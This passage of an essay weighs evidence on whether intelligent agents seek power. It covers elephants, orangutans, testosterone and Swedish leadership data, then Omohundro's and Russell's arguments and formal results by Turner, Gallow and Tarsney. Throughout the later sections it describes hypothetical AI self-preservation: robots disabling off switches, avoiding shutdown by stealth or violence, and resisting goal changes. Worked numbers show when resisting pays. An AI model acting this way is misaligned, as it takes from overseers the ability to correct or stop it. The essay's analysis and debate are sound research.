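Zador and LeCun also say that these females live in "tightly cooperative groups," and suggest that people descended from elephants might associate intelligence with cooperation. But the Sri Lankan females lived in loose, changing groups, and adults were often alone. The African females spent more time together and had clearer ranks. De Silva and colleagues attribute the difference to habitat. On the dry savannah, elephants need one another's protection and the knowledge of older females. In Sri Lanka, rain is more reliable and no predator threatens an adult, so a female who dislikes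 her position can leave.

### Orangutans

Female orangutans are the better example of an intelligent animal with little interest in rank. On Borneo they spend less than a fifth of their time with another adult, according to *Female philopatry and its social benefits among Bornean orangutans* (van Noordwijk, Arora and colleagues, 2012). The conservation group Orangutan Republik reports 29 aggressive encounters between females in a nine-year study that covered more than 22,300 hours, or about one every 770 hours.

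*Female-Female Competition in Bornean Orangutans* (Knott, Beaudrot and colleagues, 2008) found that the females actively avoided one another. It also found preliminary evidence that they defend the core of their ranges, so they may seek to control food and space but not other females. However, *The dark side of the red ape* (Marzec, Kunz and colleagues, 2016) describes a young female who attacked an older one with the help of a male, her companion that week, who inflicted the fatal wounds. It was the first killing of one female by another in more than 26,000 hours of observation.

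Male orangutans are much more competitive than the 2019 article implies when it says they "occasionally fight" over females. Some adult males grow wide cheek pads, called flanges, while others go without them for years. *No More Sneaking Around* (Kralick, 2026) reports that flanged males fight and severely injure one another, and that males of both kinds sometimes force females to mate. *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans* reports that on Sumatra the dominant flanged male can keep a fertile female almost to himself for weeks. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* estimates that flanged males fathered at least 90% of the infants in one population. But *Flanged males have higher reproductive success in a completely wild orangutan population* found that no single male could monopolise the females in another.

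LeCun also used orangutans in the 2019 thread to argue that instrumental goals are weak. But an animal that lives alone has few others to dominate, so the females' lack of ranks may reflect their solitary life more than a lack of desire for rank. The critics could have cited stronger evidence from less intelligent animals. Worker ants form dominance hierarchies, and the phrase "pecking order" comes from research on hens, so a drive for rank does not need much intelligence.

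### Testosterone

Zador and LeCun point to testosterone to explain the contrast between males and females. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* explains that male Asian elephants go through periods of *musth*, a reproductive state that begins with a surge of testosterone and related hormones. Musth comes and goes in the same animal, so intelligence is a poor explanation for it. *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females* also reports that males scored higher than females on ratings of aggressiveness.

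Among people, though, testosterone levels are only weakly related to aggression. Shawn Geniole and colleagues combined the available studies in 2020 and found a correlation of 0.05 between natural levels and aggression, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variance in aggression. In experiments that gave people the hormone, the correlation was also 0.05 and could have been due to chance.

Large doses have a somewhat clearer effect. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males*, a meta-analysis by Chegeni and colleagues, combines 12 randomised trials with 562 men. Men who took steroids rated themselves about 0.17 standard deviations more aggressive, which is a small effect. Ordinary replacement treatment for men with low testosterone did not make them more aggressive, according to *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly*. In one of the 12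 trials, Justin Carré and colleagues gave 114 men a testosterone gel or a placebo. The hormone made no clear difference overall, but it made men with poor self-control more aggressive.

Aggression is also an imperfect measure of the desire for power. Wagels, Votinov and colleagues (2018), in *Exogenous Testosterone Enhances the Reactivity to Social Provocation in Males*, note evidence that testosterone makes people seek status. In a 2016 experiment, Jean-Claude Dreher and colleagues gave 40 men testosterone or a placebo before a game about dividing money. The men on testosterone punished unfair offers more harshly but also rewarded generous offers more. Both responses could raise a man's standing, so testosterone may increase his desire for status, while circumstances may determine how he pursues it. Zador and LeCun's comparison between testosterone and intelligence is plausible for differences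 between male and female animals, but the correlations in humans are too weak to support it.

### Who gets power

Intelligent people are somewhat more likely to lead. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27, considerably lower than researchers had previously thought. This means intelligence accounts for about 7% of the variance in leadership. The correlation was stronger when other people judged a leader's intelligence than when the leader took a test, so appearing intelligent may matter more than actual ability. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) note that personality traits predict leadership about as well, and that earlier researchers had rarely tested intelligence and personality together.

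Sweden has unusually good data because almost every man born between 1951 and 1980 took a military test at about 18, before he had any power. The test scored cognitive ability from 1 to 9, and psychologists interviewed men who scored 5 or more and rated their leadership potential on the same scale. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to records of candidates and occupations. The table gives averages for men in 2011, except for the population figures, which pool six election years.

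| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Male population | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Council candidates who were not elected | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

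Politicians were more intelligent than average, and those in more important offices scored higher on average than those in lesser ones. Family privilege does not explain this, since politicians also outscored their own siblings by a wide margin. Yet doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher than members of parliament. Zador and LeCun are therefore right that people in power are rarely the most intelligent, but they leave out that intelligence improves a person's chances of gaining power.

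Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. Members of parliament score about 0.7 standard deviations above the population average. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a man with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, is about four times as likely to enter parliament as an average man. But only about 2% of men score at least that high, so they would make up only about a tenth of parliament.

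Using the same military tests, Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer found a similar pattern in business in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). The median chief executive of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, other personal traits and height. But for every chief executive of a large company, more than a hundred male managers had a better combination of traits than the median chief executive and did not get such a job during the seven years of the study.

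### Who wants it

Zador and LeCun's sentence is about people who *seek* power, whether or not they get it. The closest match in the Swedish data is the men who stood for a council and lost. They scored 0.4 points above the population, compared with 1.3 points for members of parliament. Dal Bó and colleagues also found that parties put their more able candidates higher on the ballot. The comparison is imperfect because parties choose whom to nominate, and many people who enter local politics care about policy or enjoy the company.

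Personality tests come closer to measuring the desire for power. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues combined 48 samples of people tested for mental ability and for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends). Mental ability had close to zero correlation with each of the three traits. This supports Zador and LeCun better than their own remark about who seeks power does, because it separates the desire for control from the ability to gain it.

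### Dominance and prestige

People can also gain power without forcing anyone. In *The Evolution of Prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White distinguished dominance, which is status taken by force or threat, from *prestige*, which others grant freely because they value someone's skill or knowledge. For example, people may offer a respected hunter the best seat because they hope to learn from him. Henrich and Gil-White argued that prestige evolved with human culture, since people who stayed close to the most skilled and deferred to them learned more from them.

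In an experiment published in 2013, Joey Cheng and colleagues had 191 students work in small groups on a problem about surviving on the Moon. Members had more influence on the group's answer if the others saw them as dominant, and also if the others saw them as prestigious.

The reassurance in the 2019 article is limited because it concerns only the drive for dominance. Intelligence helps people acquire skills that attract followers, and those followers give them power they may never have wanted. A machine that gave excellent advice could gain influence over people in the same way, without any drive to dominate. However, prestige usually lasts only as long as others can withdraw their respect, so much would depend on whether people could still stop taking the advice.

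### Did intelligence evolve to beat rivals?

Zador and LeCun concede that among our primate ancestors "intelligence was key to social dominance." The *social competition hypothesis* holds that competition of this kind was a cause of human intelligence. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates need their intelligence mainly to deal with one another, and later researchers, including Mark Flinn, David Geary and Carol Ward, emphasised rivalry between groups of allies. An animal that can guess what a rival intends, hide its own plans and pick good allies will do better than one that cannot. Later generations then face more capable rivals, which favours still more intelligence.

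If the hypothesis is true, some of what people call intelligence consists of skills for gaining power. This weakens Zador and LeCun's comparison with horns, because horns also evolved in many species partly for fighting rivals. But an animal can have a skill without wanting to use it, and even if intelligence and the desire for rank shared an evolutionary origin, that would not show that intelligence produces the desire.

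The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Richard Byrne and Nadia Corp found in 2004 that primate species with a larger neocortex deceive one another more often. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did, which suggests that finding fruit mattered more than managing companions. Orangutans are also hard to explain under the hypothesis, since they are highly intelligent but live mostly alone.

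### When control is worth having

Groups of Asian elephants clash much more often where there is food worth fighting over. Gautam and Vidya (2023), in *Do food distribution and competitor density affect agonistic behaviour*, studied females beside the Kabini reservoir in southern India. A dam built in the early 1970s created a dry-season grassland there, with about three times as much grass as the nearby forest. The researchers saw 92 encounters between clans (large social groups of females and their young), and 84 involved threats, shoving or one side driving the other away. In a neighbouring forest, an earlier researcher followed three clans for three years and saw one such encounter.

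Ranks among females within the Kabini clans remained weak, but clans fought for control of the grass, and the losers often had to leave. Gautam and Vidya describe the fighting as a flexible response to a new environment. The dam is too recent for natural selection to have given the elephants a new drive, and nothing suggests that they became more intelligent, but they could now gain more by keeping others out.

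The critics' examples show that high intelligence can exist without much appetite for dominance, since one such species is enough to prove it possible. They can't show how an intelligent agent will act when controlling others would serve its goal, because female orangutans and Sri Lankan elephants seldom face that situation. The Kabini elephants do face it, and they fight. But their readiness to compete for food evolved, so they can't show whether a machine without that history would do the same.

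## Can reasoning about goals replace a survival instinct?

The main reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun is that a machine, unlike the Kabini elephants, would not need to inherit a readiness to compete. If it has a goal and can work out what the goal requires, it will conclude that it has to keep running, because it achieves nothing while it is off.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk*, the published transcript (Omohundro 2009), describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Its makers assume they can always unplug it, but the robot will try to prevent this because it can't play chess while unplugged, which is a terrible outcome by its own standard. It will also copy itself to other machines and steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess."

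Omohundro (2013) spells out the reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives*. If the robot expects someone to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill that person, and its chess goal gives it no reason not to. It also has a reason to rob banks, because the money would pay for chess books and tutors. It would resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

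Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives," meaning that a system will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. But they are instrumental goals, so the robot would drop them if they stopped helping it play chess. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

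Bostrom lists five instrumental goals: staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and gaining resources. He argues that an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future" can do more to achieve it by still existing later, so the agent has a reason to stay in operation even if it places no value on its own life. A program that can copy itself exactly loses little when one copy stops, so Bostrom thinks protecting its goals may matter more to it than protecting any particular machine.

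This argument challenges the critics' unstated premise that only natural selection could make a machine seek survival or power. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalls hearing that his reasoning "only applies to evolved systems." He replies that it applies to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees and companies. Companies are a weak example, since the people who run them evolved, but his reasoning does not assume that the agent evolved.

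The argument assumes that the agent chooses consistently, always taking the action with the best expected result. Omohundro argues that capable AIs would come to do this because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. He expects an AI able to redesign itself to remove such flaws. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent can keep some inconsistencies without losing much if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit them.

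### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell's version of the argument is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. In the 2019 thread he said that anyone could express it as a small *Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of a series of choices. It has four parts:

- the *states*, or situations the agent can be in
- the *actions* available in each state
- the probability that each action leads to each possible next state
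- the *reward* the agent receives along the way

The process is named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov because these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Solving the process means finding the choice in each state that gives the highest expected total reward.

Russell gave no numbers, but they are easy to add. Suppose that delivering the coffee earns the robot 1 and nothing else earns anything. If the robot sets off at once, a person switches it off on the way with probability *q*. If it first disables the switch, at a cost of *c* in time and battery power, it is certain to deliver the coffee. Its expected reward is then:

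- 1 − *q* if it leaves the switch alone
- 1 − *c* if it disables the switch

The robot does better by disabling the switch whenever *c* is less than *q*.

| Chance of shutdown (*q*) | Cost of disabling (*c*) | Leave switch alone | Disable switch | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Disable |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.98 | Disable |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | Leave alone |
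| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leave alone |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disable |

The last row matches Russell's example, in which the robot can press a button that "switches off" the human and pressing it has no downside. He could therefore say that the robot will press it however small the chance of shutdown. If disabling the switch has a downside, a robot that people rarely interrupt will leave it alone.

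A designer could add a penalty, *p*, for touching the switch. The robot then disables it only if *c* + *p* is less than *q*, and since a probability can't exceed 1, a penalty of 1 is always enough. But the penalty has to grow with the value of the task. If success is worth 1,000 instead of 1, the robot compares *c* + *p* with 1,000*q*. With a 1% chance of shutdown, 1,000*q* is 10, which is far more than a penalty of 1. The penalty also covers only the actions the designer thought of. A robot that loses points for touching the switch might lock the room that contains it. Omohundro raised a similar problem in his 2008 talk, where he imagined that an AI with a built-in revulsion to altering its own code might build a second agent to alter it.

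The motive to disable the switch is much stronger when the task has no end. Suppose the robot brings coffee every morning, with a 1% chance each morning that someone switches it off for good, and each cup counts 99% as much as the one before. This *discounting* keeps the total finite. If nobody can switch the robot off, the expected total is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100 cups. With a working switch, it is 0.99 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. So disabling the switch is worth about 50 cups, compared with a hundredth of a cup on the single errand. If each cup counts only half as much as the one before, the totals are 2 and 1.96, and the gain shrinks to 0.04 of a cup.

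In all these versions the robot treats shutdown as bad luck, like a lightning strike. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, shows that the result can reverse if the robot is unsure what the person wants and takes the person's use of the switch as a sign that its plan is bad. Russell's warning that machines will resist shutdown therefore applies to machines that pursue a fixed objective, not to every possible machine.

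### The argument on Facebook

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell presented the coffee robot as a refutation of the *Terminator* article. He emphasised that the example involved no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. He wrote that his point could not be addressed "because it's a simple mathematical observation."

LeCun answered that the motive disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and then "you can turn it off." This is correct for a single errand, because the robot then has nothing left to gain. Bostrom describes a possible exception, in which an agent that has to make 32 paperclips could check its work again and again, and keep acquiring resources to do so. He adds that this happens only if using the extra resources has no relevant downside. If the coffee robot thinks there is one chance in a thousand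 that it served tea by mistake, staying on to correct the error is worth at most a thousandth as much as delivering the coffee, and almost any downside outweighs that. But LeCun's answer doesn't address the time before the delivery, when the robot still has the motive and somebody might most need to stop it. It also doesn't apply to a robot whose job never ends.

LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than hardwired ones. The coffee robot tests this more exactly than the orangutans he cited. On a single errand, avoiding shutdown is worth *q*, which can never be more than the value of the coffee. He is right in the sense that a means can't be worth more than the end it serves. But a weak motive is enough to make the robot avoid shutdown if nothing opposes it, and a long-running task can produce a strong one.

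LeCun argued more broadly that nobody would be foolish enough to build a very powerful machine with an open-ended objective and no safeguards, just as nobody builds cars without brakes. Russell replied that developers give machines the wrong objectives all the time. He cited LeCun's own remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier as proof that the company had chosen the wrong objective. LeCun found this unremarkable, since the company had noticed the problem and fixed it. Both had a point, but the fix was possible partly because Facebook's software did not try to prevent it. By Omohundro's reasoning about checkers, a machine that planned ahead would have a reason to try.

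LeCun's strongest point was about the AI systems of 2019. He said that developers trained these systems in advance and that the systems then carried out their tasks without using the objective, so they couldn't invent new strategies to achieve it. The coffee argument doesn't apply to a system that doesn't plan towards a goal. This reply has weakened as developers have built agents that plan and carry out long tasks, though how far those agents pursue goals in Russell's sense remains an open question.

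Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the best solution. A robot that attacks people risks retaliation, and people might build other robots to protect themselves. A robot powerful enough to ignore these risks would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its switch. He compared the killer robot to someone who, when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, answers 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural one.

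A small change to the model lets the robot avoid shutdown without violence. With a 10% chance of shutdown, leaving the switch alone gives a value of 0.90. Suppose that attacking the person prevents the shutdown but carries a 30% chance that others destroy the robot before it delivers, which gives 0.70. Suppose also that slipping out by a back door, where nobody can reach the switch, lowers the value by 0.02, to 0.98. The robot takes the back door because that option has the highest value. Zador is right that violence may be a poor strategy, but his alternative still leaves people unable to switch off the robot. Russell made the same objection, saying that a robot that prevents anyone from ever switching it off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

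None of these replies refutes Russell's central claim that nobody has to build in an emotion or an instinct. That claim defeats the argument that machines will not resist shutdown because they did not evolve. Russell went further the same year in a magazine article directed partly at Pinker and LeCun, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He wrote that machines will have such desires "as subgoals of any objective we do build in." The word "any" is too strong. Omohundro himself excludes what he calls "perverse" goals, such as a goal of turning oneself off, and in the table above even the ordinary goal of fetching coffee sometimes favours leaving the switch alone.

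The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, thought the main question was whether people can handle machines whose objectives don't quite match human values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, whereas Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that a single person might release a dangerous AI out of greed or stupidity, whatever precautions everyone else took.

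Alexander Turner, who was then trying to prove mathematically that instrumental convergence exists, later reviewed the debate and found both sides confused. He pointed out that even if evolution produces a survival instinct, other processes might too. But he credited the article with a good question: if people choose the objective, why must it reward seeking power? He thought the speakers should have asked how likely seeking power is to be the best course in a given environment, considering the goals an agent might have. Whether training would teach an agent to seek power is a further question.

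The coffee robot illustrates his point about environments. If the person with the off switch is also the only one who can open the kitchen door, disabling that person doesn't help the robot get coffee, even though its goal is the same. Russell's proof covers one imaginary office, and Turner and others then looked for theorems that cover many environments.

### Why people don't fight over coffee

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raised a simpler objection in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, an April 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise it needs to survive. Mitchell replied that people don't work like this. Someone who goes to get a colleague a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources or make sure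 nobody can interfere.

This is true, but we would expect it from the arithmetic. If the errand is worth £2 to someone and there is a 1% chance of an interruption, preventing the interruption is worth two pence. Locking a colleague in a meeting room would end a friendship and probably lose the person their job. People have many goals, and most of them weigh against taking extreme measures for a small one. Human restraint could also come from limited planning or from social norms. The source matters because a machine might share one of these and lack the others.

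Mitchell mentions the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who compares the single-minded AI of these stories to a corporation that pursues profit at any cost. She takes this as a sign of where the fear comes from. Russell used a similar comparison in the 2019 thread, saying that fossil-fuel companies had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier and had outwitted everyone else. The employees of such a company have ordinary consciences, but the company rewards them mainly for profit. This suggests that an organisation with narrow goals can behave ruthlessly even if its members, who have competing goals, would not do so in everyday life.

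Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns of serious dangers from AI, but in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* he objects to the assumption that AI models focus on one narrow goal and says that they are psychologically far more complex. Kahn (2026) covers the essay in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*. Having many goals is not enough to remove the problem, because staying in operation would help with most of them. The mixture has to include something that weighs specifically against resisting people.

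Limited planning probably explains some human restraint too. Most people fetching coffee never consider sabotage, and working out a plan would take more effort than the two pence is worth. Mitchell points out that nobody worries about an AI video generator securing resources before it makes a video. But such a generator doesn't plan for its own future, so the argument doesn't imply that it would. Restraint that comes from limited planning offers little reassurance about more capable machines, since Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at noticing what would help them.

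A request for coffee comes with limits that nobody needs to state, and social norms may be their most important source. *Fetch The Coffee!*, an online response to the 2019 debate, uses this to defend LeCun. It contrasts a simple machine built only to carry coffee with a general-purpose servant that has to work out what a request means. The servant must understand that people want the coffee now, not after a detour through Timbuktu, and that a photograph of a cup won't do. It would be strange if a machine that understood all this also concluded that killing someone on the way was acceptable.

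This is a better argument than LeCun's remark about stupidity, and it fits systems that learn from human language. But a system can understand a norm without having a reason to follow it. One reader replied that the servant's real goal would be something like satisfying requests, and that it might create beings whose requests are easy to satisfy. The critics themselves insist that intelligence does not supply motives. If so, it does not supply a motive to respect people's wishes, and the servant's restraint has to come from whatever gave it its goals.

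### When the argument holds

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell show that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without any survival instinct, but only if it meets four conditions.

1. **It plans over time.** The agent must compare possible futures and choose actions for their later effects. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, Maarten Boudry observes that no chess engine resists being switched off, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. An engine looks many moves ahead, but only within the game.
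2. **Its goal extends into the future.** Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks that people confuse the lasting, non-negotiable goals of evolved creatures with the narrow targets of computer programs. The distinction is useful, but evolution is not the only possible source of a lasting goal. The robot that serves coffee every morning has one because somebody gave it an endless job.
3. **It understands shutdown and can do something about it.** Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only inside the space of moves it searches. Omohundro's robot would need a model of the world that included its plug, the person reaching for it, and the fact that pulling it ends the game.
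4. **No stronger goal opposes resistance.** What the agent gains by avoiding shutdown must outweigh what it loses, including the effort, the risk of retaliation, and any value it places on obeying or not harming people.

A chess engine doesn't meet the first three conditions, and a person fetching coffee usually doesn't meet the fourth. Developers have commercial reasons to build agents that plan, work on long projects and understand the computers they run on. Russell and LeCun disagree mainly about whether training will also give such agents a strong enough reason to accept being switched off.

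## How much have the formal results on power-seeking proved?

Russell's coffee robot has only one goal, so the example can't show how many goals would give a machine a reason to avoid shutdown. Turner, Smith and colleagues set out to count them in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), to clarify the dispute between writers such as Omohundro and Russell and critics such as Zador and LeCun.

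### Counting goals at a fork

A robot is at a fork. One path leads to a room where it switches off for good. The other leads to a corridor with three rooms, and the robot can enter any one of them and stay there. We don't know the robot's goal, so we give each of the four rooms a random reward. Each room is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the corridor is the better choice three times in four.

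The result doesn't depend on how we draw the rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 4, 2 and 0, can be distributed among the rooms in 24 ways. The largest falls on the "off" room in 6 of them and on a corridor room in the other 18. Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an *orbit*. Roughly, they proved that if one path offers a copy of everything the other offers, under different labels, then in every orbit at least as many rearrangements favour the path with more options as favour the other. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) raised the share favouring the path with more options to at least three-quarters for a small example much like this one.

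If Pac-Man turns towards a ghost, the game ends, while the other directions keep thousands of possible endings open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even among those unrelated to the game's usual score. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps one in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it as the best result an agent could get from its present position, averaged over all the goals it might have. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot can expect 1/2 in the "off" room. From the corridor it can expect 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

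This definition of power does not guarantee that seeking power is the best choice. In one of their examples, the first road leads directly to two outcomes, while the second leads to a third outcome and, by a detour, to the same two. The second road gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the better choice for only a third of random goals, because the best outcome is usually one of the two that the first road reaches sooner.

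### What the theorem assumes

The robot in the example always makes the best choice for its goal, which real trained systems rarely do. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the result can hold without this assumption. A robot that always heads for the worst room would also choose the corridor three times in four. So would one that settles for any room above some standard, if only one room meets it. The result depends instead on what they call *retargetability*, meaning that a change of goal can redirect the agent to one outcome as easily as to another.

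Other assumptions are harder to relax. The robot has to be patient. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare the "off" room with the corridor itself, and the odds would be even. It also has to know where each path leads and be able to see where it is, and its world must have a finite number of situations. Finally, the three corridor rooms have to be different outcomes for the robot. If it can't tell them apart, or doesn't care which one it is in, it effectively has two options, and the odds are even again.

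Finally, the count gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, although nobody chooses an AI's goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, and they say their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner (2022) went further in the summary of his doctoral thesis and wrote that because most goals conflict with people's, an agent "would very probably resist correction." He was inferring a probability about real machines from a count of possible goals, and the philosophers who responded have mostly attacked this inference.

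### Gallow's agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the random goals for the sake of argument. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we don't know, and assigns a random value to every complete way the world could go, including what Sia does along the way. This allows for desires that the fork leaves out, such as a wish to obey. No outcome is more likely than another to please Sia, and knowing how much she likes one doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others.

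Gallow finds three biases.

- Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to fall in the middle. The value of a certain outcome varies more, so it is more often the highest on the list (and more often the lowest).
- She leans towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them leads to the better of two random values, and changing them leads to only one. If all three values are drawn in the same way, she keeps her desires two times in three.
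- She leans towards choices that lead to more choices. If a game offers a different prize on each of five days and ends when she takes one, four of the five possible plans begin by waiting.

Gallow does not find a general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as survival and resources. A preference for further choices is not the same as a preference for staying alive. In his example, a Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so a Sia who commits to a plan in advance will probably play roulette.

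Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful from what is worth pursuing. He writes that being a billionaire would help him, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes a related point in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to *promote* a goal. Sharadin considers two accounts, that the action makes success more probable and that it makes the world fit the goal better, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusion.

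### Single plans and groups of plans

Part of Gallow's case rests on a proof that, for any two plans, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. A reader of his earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that this is the wrong comparison. Sia may be as likely to prefer a plan that makes a million small changes to the world as one that first improves her technology and then makes bigger changes. But it could still be true that nearly all the plans that best satisfy some desire or other begin by improving technology, which is what instrumental convergence means.

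The fork shows how both can be right. The plans "go to the 'off' room" and "go to the first corridor room" are each equally likely to be better than the other, as Gallow's proof requires. Yet the robot enters the corridor three times in four, because three plans start there. Gallow's bias towards further choices is the same effect, so he and Turner disagree less about the mathematics than about how often real decisions resemble the fork. Gallow told the reader that two biases work in opposite directions. More plans begin by gaining power, but each of them tends to leave more to chance, and he did not know which bias would be stronger.

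Another reader raised a deeper objection to both approaches. An agent that likes one outcome will probably like similar ones, so the values it assigns to outcomes should not be treated as independent. The reader also argued that no probability distribution over all possible goals is natural, and that the only one that isn't arbitrary is the one that actual training produces.

### Must a rational agent keep its goals?

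Gallow calls the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and Omohundro's example of a chess robot that refuses to learn checkers depends on it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They say an agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take a necessary means to a goal it has. Once it has dropped a goal, it no longer has that goal, so not pursuing it isn't irrational in this sense.

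This would explain why someone who gives up the ambition to be a concert pianist has not necessarily made a mistake. It is less reassuring about an agent that foresees the change. While the chess robot still has its old goal, it can compare the results of allowing the change with those of preventing it. Even if the three philosophers are right that the robot is not *obliged* to resist, it may still do so.

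### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state what is true in the thesis without relying on a particular environment such as Turner's. His agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value. He assumes almost nothing about its goals except that it has some and that no outcome is favoured in advance. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of possible results, including gambles.

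Suppose position A allows every outcome that position B allows, and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is then more likely to choose A than B. If A extends the range of possible outcomes in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose A and will accept some risk to get it. The same reasoning applies to survival, because a destroyed agent has only one possible future, and a surviving agent could usually get much the same future by doing nothing.

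But real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, and then there may be no fact about which position gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one and get one of the other three at random, or pick a favourite and get it with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Tarsney's proof uses two kinds of agent, one easy to please and one hard to please. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, each agent's expected values from the two options are as follows.

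| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Pick a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes good, one bad) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Hard to please (one outcome good, three bad) | 0.33 | 0.50 |

An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers positions that protect it from that outcome, while an agent that is content with only one outcome prefers positions that give it the best chance of reaching it. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose.

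The exception is an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every goal would make such power attractive, unless the agent expected to do very well without it or had to give up a great deal to get it. The thesis may predict little in a world where many strong rivals make grabbing power risky. Its usefulness therefore depends on how far ahead of everyone else a machine might get, which is a question about ability rather than motives.

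Tarsney also points out that power need not come at other people's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would all go along with whatever any of them suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. Turner and colleagues left open the question of when seeking power means taking it from others.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would help with many goals, and the second is that many agents would pursue it. The third, which he calls *catastrophic goal pursuit*, is that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He thinks the risk argument needs the third claim, which the first two do not imply. Money would help Thorstad with many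 of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that none of the leading defences establishes the third claim, and he makes three objections to Turner's theorem in particular.

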